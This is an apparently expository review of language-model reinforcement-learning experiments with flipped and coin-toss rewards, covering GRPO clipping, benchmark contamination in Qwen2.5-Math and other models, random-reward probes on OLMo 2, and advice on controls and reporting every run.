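Some experiments with flipped rewards measure only robustness to noise, although they resemble memorisation tests. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had true rewards for only 20% of their training questions. A helper network predicted whether the answers to the remaining 80% were right. To test the effect of errors in these predictions, they flipped each predicted reward with probability p and left the true rewards unchanged. The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten benchmarks.

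| Flip probability | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68.10 |
| 0.3 | 67.38 |
| 0.5 | 67.09 |
| 0.7 | 58.10 |
| 0.9 | 47.10 |

Each flip applies to a single prediction for a newly written rollout and isn't tied to the question, so one answer to a question may have its reward flipped while the next does not. Because this noise is fresh, the small loss up to p = 0.5 is not evidence for or against memorisation.

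The large losses at flip probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 occur because the helper is then wrong more often than right. If it is right 80% of the time before flipping, a flip probability of 0.9 leaves it right only 26% of the time, and the model learns to prefer wrong answers on four out of five questions.

The score at p = 0.5 is harder to explain. The flipped rewards contain no information, so the model should do about as well as one trained only on the 20% of questions with true rewards. But the model trained only on those questions scored 62.72, more than four points lower. Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the true rewards and GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group. The true rewards could keep the model from getting worse, but they don't explain why it did better than a model that had the same true rewards and no noise. The difference may come partly from chance or from the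 additional training, as rewards unrelated to the answer can sometimes raise scores on their own.

### A cleaner test

A better test would use random keys that the model can find. The experimenter could sample 96 answers to each problem from the untrained model and keep only problems for which at least four different answers each appear five or more times. Different ways of writing the same answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, should count as one. For each remaining problem, the experimenter would pick the key from four of these answers with equal probability and keep it fixed throughout training.

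The right answer has no advantage in this draw, and neither does the model's favourite mistake. No rule can therefore earn an average reward above 0.25, while a perfect memoriser earns 1. If a model remembers a share m of the keys and does no better than chance on the rest,

$$m = \frac{\text{reward} - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

A training reward of 0.7 gives m = 0.6. Each key contains 2 bits, so a model that has memorised 60% of 2,000 keys has stored about 2,400 bits. As with the maze levels, a small set of problems needs a baseline calculated from its actual keys.

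An answer that the model gives 5% of the time appears in at least one of eight rollouts on 34% of visits. If that rate holds, the probability that the answer appears at least once over 15 visits is 99.8%. But training often makes a model's answers less varied, so a rare answer could disappear before the model has produced it in a rollout. The experimenter should therefore record how often each key appears in the rollouts, and calculate m separately for the keys that appeared.

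This version completely replaces the original task, much as a flip probability of 0.5 does in the mazes. To test whether a model that has learned a good rule also memorises exceptions, the experimenter could keep the right keys for 80% of the problems and assign each of the rest a random one of three verified wrong answers. On those problems, a model that can't tell the three apart matches at most a third of the keys. A higher share would show that it has memorised some of them, even if its average reward over all problems hardly changes.

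The controls from the maze test also apply here. In the four-answer version, the reward should not rise clearly above 0.25 if a new key is drawn at every visit. Eight problems can serve as the small training set.

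## Coin-toss rewards in language-model training

In some experiments, a program tosses a new coin for every rollout and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the model wrote. This resembles a flipping test at p = 0.5, except that the model has nothing to memorise because each rollout gets a new toss. No policy is better than any other, since every way of answering gets an average reward of 0.5.

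If a model trained with coin-toss rewards gets better at mathematics, the improvement must come from what it had already learned, from the prompts or from the update rule. Some models do get better, by more than 20 percentage points in the best-known case. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is contamination, which means that the model's earlier training data included test questions or answers.

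### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a problem. The first six are right and the last two are wrong. The coin comes up heads for rollouts 1, 4 and 6, which get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each of the three rewarded rollouts an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29 and each of the other five an advantage of −0.375/0.484 = −0.775.

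The advantages of the six right answers add up to 3 × 1.29 − 3 × 0.775 = 1.55, so this update favours them. But the opposite tosses, with heads for rollouts 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, are equally likely. They flip the sign of every advantage, so the total for the right answers becomes −1.55. All 256 possible results pair up this way (all heads and all tails both give advantages of zero), so the expected advantage of every rollout is exactly zero.

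When a model is usually right, coin tosses give right answers most of the penalties as well as most of the rewards, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards*. The rewards for right answers therefore don't by themselves explain why coin tosses help a good model.

Individual updates are rarely zero, though, so they add up to a random walk, and two runs with different tosses can end far apart. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that updates with an average of zero can even change a model's average behaviour. Suppose a model uses some method in 10% of its answers, and the tosses raise or lower the method's log-odds by 1 with equal probability. The model then uses it either 23% or 4% of the time, which averages about 13.6%. This effect doesn't favour habits that are already strong, since the same two steps from 90% give an average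 of about 86%, so if coin tosses reliably strengthen what a model does most often, something else must be responsible.

### Large gains in one family of models

Shao and colleagues trained ten models with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 after 300 steps, from a starting score of 49.4%.

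| Reward | Which rollouts earn it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | A random half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

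The model also eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the probability of heads was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one problem in a batch of 64 has any rollout with a reward, so the rest contribute nothing. At 0, the model doesn't change because all rewards are equal.

Most other models did not benefit from coin-toss rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin toss.

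Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math has a distinctive habit of writing Python code, which it does in 65% of its answers. Nothing runs the code, so the model also has to make up the output. Even so, 61% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. During coin-toss training, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. The Llama models in the comparison rarely or never wrote useful code, and one version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was more accurate without it. Strengthening a habit like this helps only if the habit makes the model's answers more accurate.

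Prompting alone can bring this habit out. When the experimenters made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. It scored 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, two points less than after 300 steps of coin-toss training with the usual prompt. Most of the 21.4-point gain from that training therefore can't be new mathematical ability.

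The gain was also smaller on recent questions. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American school competition, coin tosses added 10.2 points. On the 2025 papers, which came out after the models, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the model had an advantage on questions it could have seen before.

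### The clipping argument

Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. In their runs, the model writes 1,024 rollouts and then makes eight updates, each from 128 of them. After the first update, it is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. For each token, GRPO therefore compares the current probability with the probability at the time of writing. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ is the advantage, GRPO maximises

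$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and a ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. When the advantage is positive, raising $\rho$ beyond 1.2 no longer increases this quantity, so the upward push stops. When the advantage is negative, the downward push stops once $\rho$ is below 0.8.

With coin-toss rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while $\rho$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so the remaining pushes move the probability back towards its old value. The effect depends on that old value. A token that started at 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but one that started at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Only the lower limit, 0.68, can affect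 the likely token, and below that limit the remaining pushes raise its probability. Over many batches, likely tokens could gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the program in some runs. In others, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts led to a single update, which keeps $\rho$ at 1. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose and its score improved consistently. Without clipping, the score did not improve on average. However, the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and some runs with clipping removed from the program reached high scores by chance.

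Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with the same model and problems and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it, and conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

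That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because it compares typical sizes, and the ordinary signal averages zero. Over 300 updates, random pushes partly cancel and add up to about 17 times one push. A steady bias one seventeenth as large would add up to about the same amount. Chen and colleagues' runs are better evidence than their ratio. A model can improve without clipping, though clipping may make the improvement more dependable in some set-ups.

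They also measured entropy, the variety in a model's answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell during coin-toss training with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve either way, so falling entropy can't fully explain the improvement. Clipping kept training stable. A Llama model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its updates became enormous.

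In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

### Recalled test answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

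This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in the model's training data, but it doesn't prove that coin-toss training works by helping the model recall their answers. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gets common benchmark problems right when the numbers in them are changed, which it couldn't do from stored answers alone.

Wu and colleagues therefore built a test with no answers to recall. Their RandomCalculation problems are long arithmetic expressions, made from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on 700 problems with five calculation steps, or 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others. Many answers have long decimals that the model would hardly ever match exactly, so in the runs with correct rewards a rollout got partial credit for coming close:

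$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 50 and the model's answer is 50.2, the reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.898.

The model improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Training with coin-toss rewards was unstable and produced small, unreliable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

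They also connect contamination with clipping. The tokens of a memorised answer often have a probability of around 0.85, which puts the upper clipping limit above 1, where it can't be reached. In ten-step calculations, a typical probability is 0.5, and the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Small random updates would mostly keep the probability between these limits and cancel out. If clipping has an effect, it would favour recalled answers over calculated ones.

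In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As training with wrong-answer rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. Llama's perplexity rose on both. The Qwen result fits a model that is getting better at producing stored answers and worse at modelling mathematical text in general.

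They then copied the trained model's internal signals into the untrained model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the newly correct answers. Signals from layers up to 20 worked well, but signals from layer 21 onwards worked much less well. They conclude from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain units in these layers raised or lowered the model's score on contaminated tests. The same copying had little effect in Llama.

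The weak point is how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this could also happen because the model had started to use a better method. The perplexity results also come from training with fixed wrong answers, which, unlike coin tosses, contain information about the problems. Even on LiveMathBench the score rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions with correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its answers better or to use abilities it already had. Recall probably explains a good part of the gain on MATH-500, but their own results don't rule out other causes.

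### The starting model's accuracy

Chen and colleagues propose that coin tosses do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are right. If only right answers earned a reward, their rewards would exceed the group average by a total of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. With coin tosses, the expected total is zero. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

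In the earlier group of eight, the loss is 1.5 when six answers are right. It is largest, at 2, when four are right, and falls to 0.875 when seven are. The variance follows the same pattern, which could explain why the scores of accurate models fluctuate less during training.

But the formula is symmetrical, so a model with one right answer in eight also loses only 0.875. To get around this, Chen and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake. When most rollouts are right, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers and less from rewarding wrong ones. That still doesn't explain an improvement, because the loss is relative to training with correct rewards, and a model with a small loss still gets an expected advantage of zero for its right answers.

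The experiments support a link between a model's accuracy on the training problems and its improvement with coin-toss rewards. Ordinary Llama models get worse with coin tosses, but one that had already learned from a stronger model's written solutions improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. On harder training problems from past AIME papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little improvement, while QwQ-32B and the same Llama model improved steadily early on.

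Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination isn't the explanation. The evidence is weak for the Llama model, because they also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and the teacher model. The smaller Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination alone isn't enough, but a smaller model may also have stored fewer answers.

### Random rewards as a probe

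Mao and colleagues use coin-toss training to find out what a model could do with a little more training. Unlike the probes in Hewitt and Liang's work, this one can't learn the task from labels, because coin tosses provide none. For a starting model $\theta_0$, the measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{accuracy after coin-toss training}\right] - \text{accuracy before},$$

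averaged over the randomness in training.

They prove that the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Imagine running the training twice with the same random numbers but two different answer checkers, one of which calls 12 the right answer to a problem and the other 18. Both runs start from the same model, so they produce the same first rollouts. The coin gives both the same rewards, so both make the same update, and so on to the end. Because nothing in training ever uses the checker, replacing it changes nothing. Formally, the information that a reward $R$ gives about correctness $C$, once the problem $X$ and the training history $H$ are known, is

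$$I(R;\,C \mid H, X) = 0.$$

The model can still learn from the prompts and its own answers. The theorem doesn't imply that the model had the whole ability before training.

The main experiments use saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. Its developers first trained it on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on a smaller selection of better and more specialised material, a stage known as mid-training. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems, kept 200 of them for testing, and trained each copy for 500 steps with either correct or coin-toss rewards. The copies fall into three stages:

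- After 34 billion tokens, the model is "dormant". Correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and coin tosses by 0.5.
- At the end of the first stage of training, it is "receptive". Correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, and coin tosses by 4.3.
- After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it is "autodidactic", or self-taught. Coin tosses alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%.

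Current accuracy predicts these differences poorly. Two copies that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Other tasks and models showed similar patterns at different times, though no tested copy of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, got beyond the receptive stage.

#### The same rollouts for two learners

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many right answers a group contains. To hold that number constant, Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of the first stage of training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint write a set of rollouts, then trained both checkpoints on each set. Within a set, both checkpoints got the same text and the same coin tosses. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

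| Copy that wrote the rollouts | Copy that learned | Accuracy before | Best final accuracy | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from both sets, so the gains depend on something about the learner as well as on the quality of the rollouts.

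However, the comparison with the earlier copy's rollouts depends heavily on one run. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to an average over 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier copy did. The difference between 13.7 and 2.9 depends less on one run, since the later copy still gained an average of 11.7 points without its best run.

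#### Training without a question

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. They used a copy of the model saved late in mid-training, which scored 20.5% on real problems. Accuracy rose to as much as 68.5% in some coin-toss runs where the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number. It stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random tokens. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

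A model can't memorise the answer to a question that isn't in its training data, so the successful runs must have changed something more general. That change may be superficial. The model had only 96 tokens for each answer, so learning to be brief could raise its score without changing its arithmetic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to produce its right answers more reliably.

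#### Fresh problems with different results

Gains on newly generated problems suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation, since the model can't recall answers to problems that didn't exist yet. But the training and test problems could share templates, and OLMo 2's mid-training material included many similar arithmetic problems. The sudden gains in mid-training may partly reflect practice on those problems.

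Coin-toss rewards didn't reliably help on Wu and colleagues' problems, which were also new. The two results are compatible if coin-toss rewards can bring out a skill that a model has but rarely uses. A model that has practised short word problems may need only a small change to solve them consistently, but it can't learn to do ten-step calculations with long decimals from coin-toss rewards.

Chance could also account for part of the difference. Even where Mao and colleagues found their largest average gain, only some runs succeeded.

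### How far to trust the probe

The average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have changed by an average of between −6 and +4 points. A typical run with coin tosses therefore gains either a great deal or almost nothing, rather than about 27 points.

With such a spread, the standard error of an eight-run average is about 10 points. Across the twelve mid-training copies, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Some of this variation may be real, but eight runs are too few to rank most of the copies. "Autodidactic" is a better description of what some mid-training runs can do than of a stage the model reaches and stays in.

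In many of the charts, the main line goes through the best run for each copy, and the other runs appear as faint points. The best of several runs looks good even when training does nothing useful on average. If final scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of eight runs will typically score 14 points above the mean.

Choosing the best run by its accuracy also reintroduces information about the right answers. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice between $N$ runs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or 3 bits for eight runs, but a single bit can be enough to choose a model that scores 77% over one that scores 14%. The theorem applies to the training in each run, whereas picking the winner with an answer key uses correctness information, so the probe's result should be the average of all runs.

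### The choice of prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of coin tosses. The model got better at mathematics after training on the problems, but after training on the WildChat prompts it hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, which they chose because it has no comparable head start in mathematics, got worse with both narrow and broad prompts, though in different ways.

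They expected this because a model gives its likely answers more often, so random rewards go to those answers more often. On mathematics problems that a model can already solve, this would strengthen the right answers. That argument is incomplete if the algorithm compares each reward with an average, because chance then also penalises likely answers more often, as the group of eight shows. The result itself fits Mao and colleagues' finding that an instruction to do mathematics matters even without a question. But the two sets of prompts differ in size as well as subject. A model that sees 100 problems many times may change differently from one that sees 10,000 prompts a few times each. A run on 100 conversations would help to separate the two effects.

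Clay and colleagues also show that whether a model learns a rewarded behaviour depends on how likely it already is to produce it. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned it after some 40 steps without progress, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. Coin-toss rewards don't favour the right behaviour even when it appears, so they are even less likely to teach a model something it almost never does.

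### When a coin-toss run is useful

A coin-toss run is a good control for experiments meant to show that a new reward has taught a model something. It keeps the model, prompts and settings the same but assigns rewards by coin toss. If the new reward adds 25 points and coin tosses add 21, the information in the reward may have contributed very little.

Training with coin-toss rewards can reveal recalled answers only if the model is also tested on fresh problems. The experimenter trains the model and then tests it on both the public benchmark and new problems of the same kind and difficulty. A gain of 20 points on the benchmark and 2 on the new problems would point to recall. Similar gains on both would suggest that the model had learned to format its answers better or to use a skill it already had. A model that doesn't improve may still have memorised the benchmark, because it may have been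 giving all its stored answers before the training. Checking whether a model can complete truncated questions, as Wu and colleagues' models did, is a more direct test for contamination and needs no training.

The untrained model should also be tested with a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has been given a few worked examples or told to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without its official chat template (the standard text that marks the parts of a conversation), and that most of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. An experimenter should therefore try several ordinary prompts before training and use the best one for both models. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of problems avoids favouring the untrained model by chance.

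A run with correct rewards shows whether the model can improve on these problems. If it can't, a null result with coin tosses is uninformative. Repeating the coin-toss run with one update per batch of rollouts, and the same total number of updates, would show whether clipping matters. Because Qwen and Llama respond so differently, the same tests should cover at least one model from another family.

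Finally, the number of runs needed depends on how often runs succeed. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all fail one time in eight, and eight runs will all fail only one time in 256. The experimenter should fix the number of runs and the stopping point in advance and report every final score.
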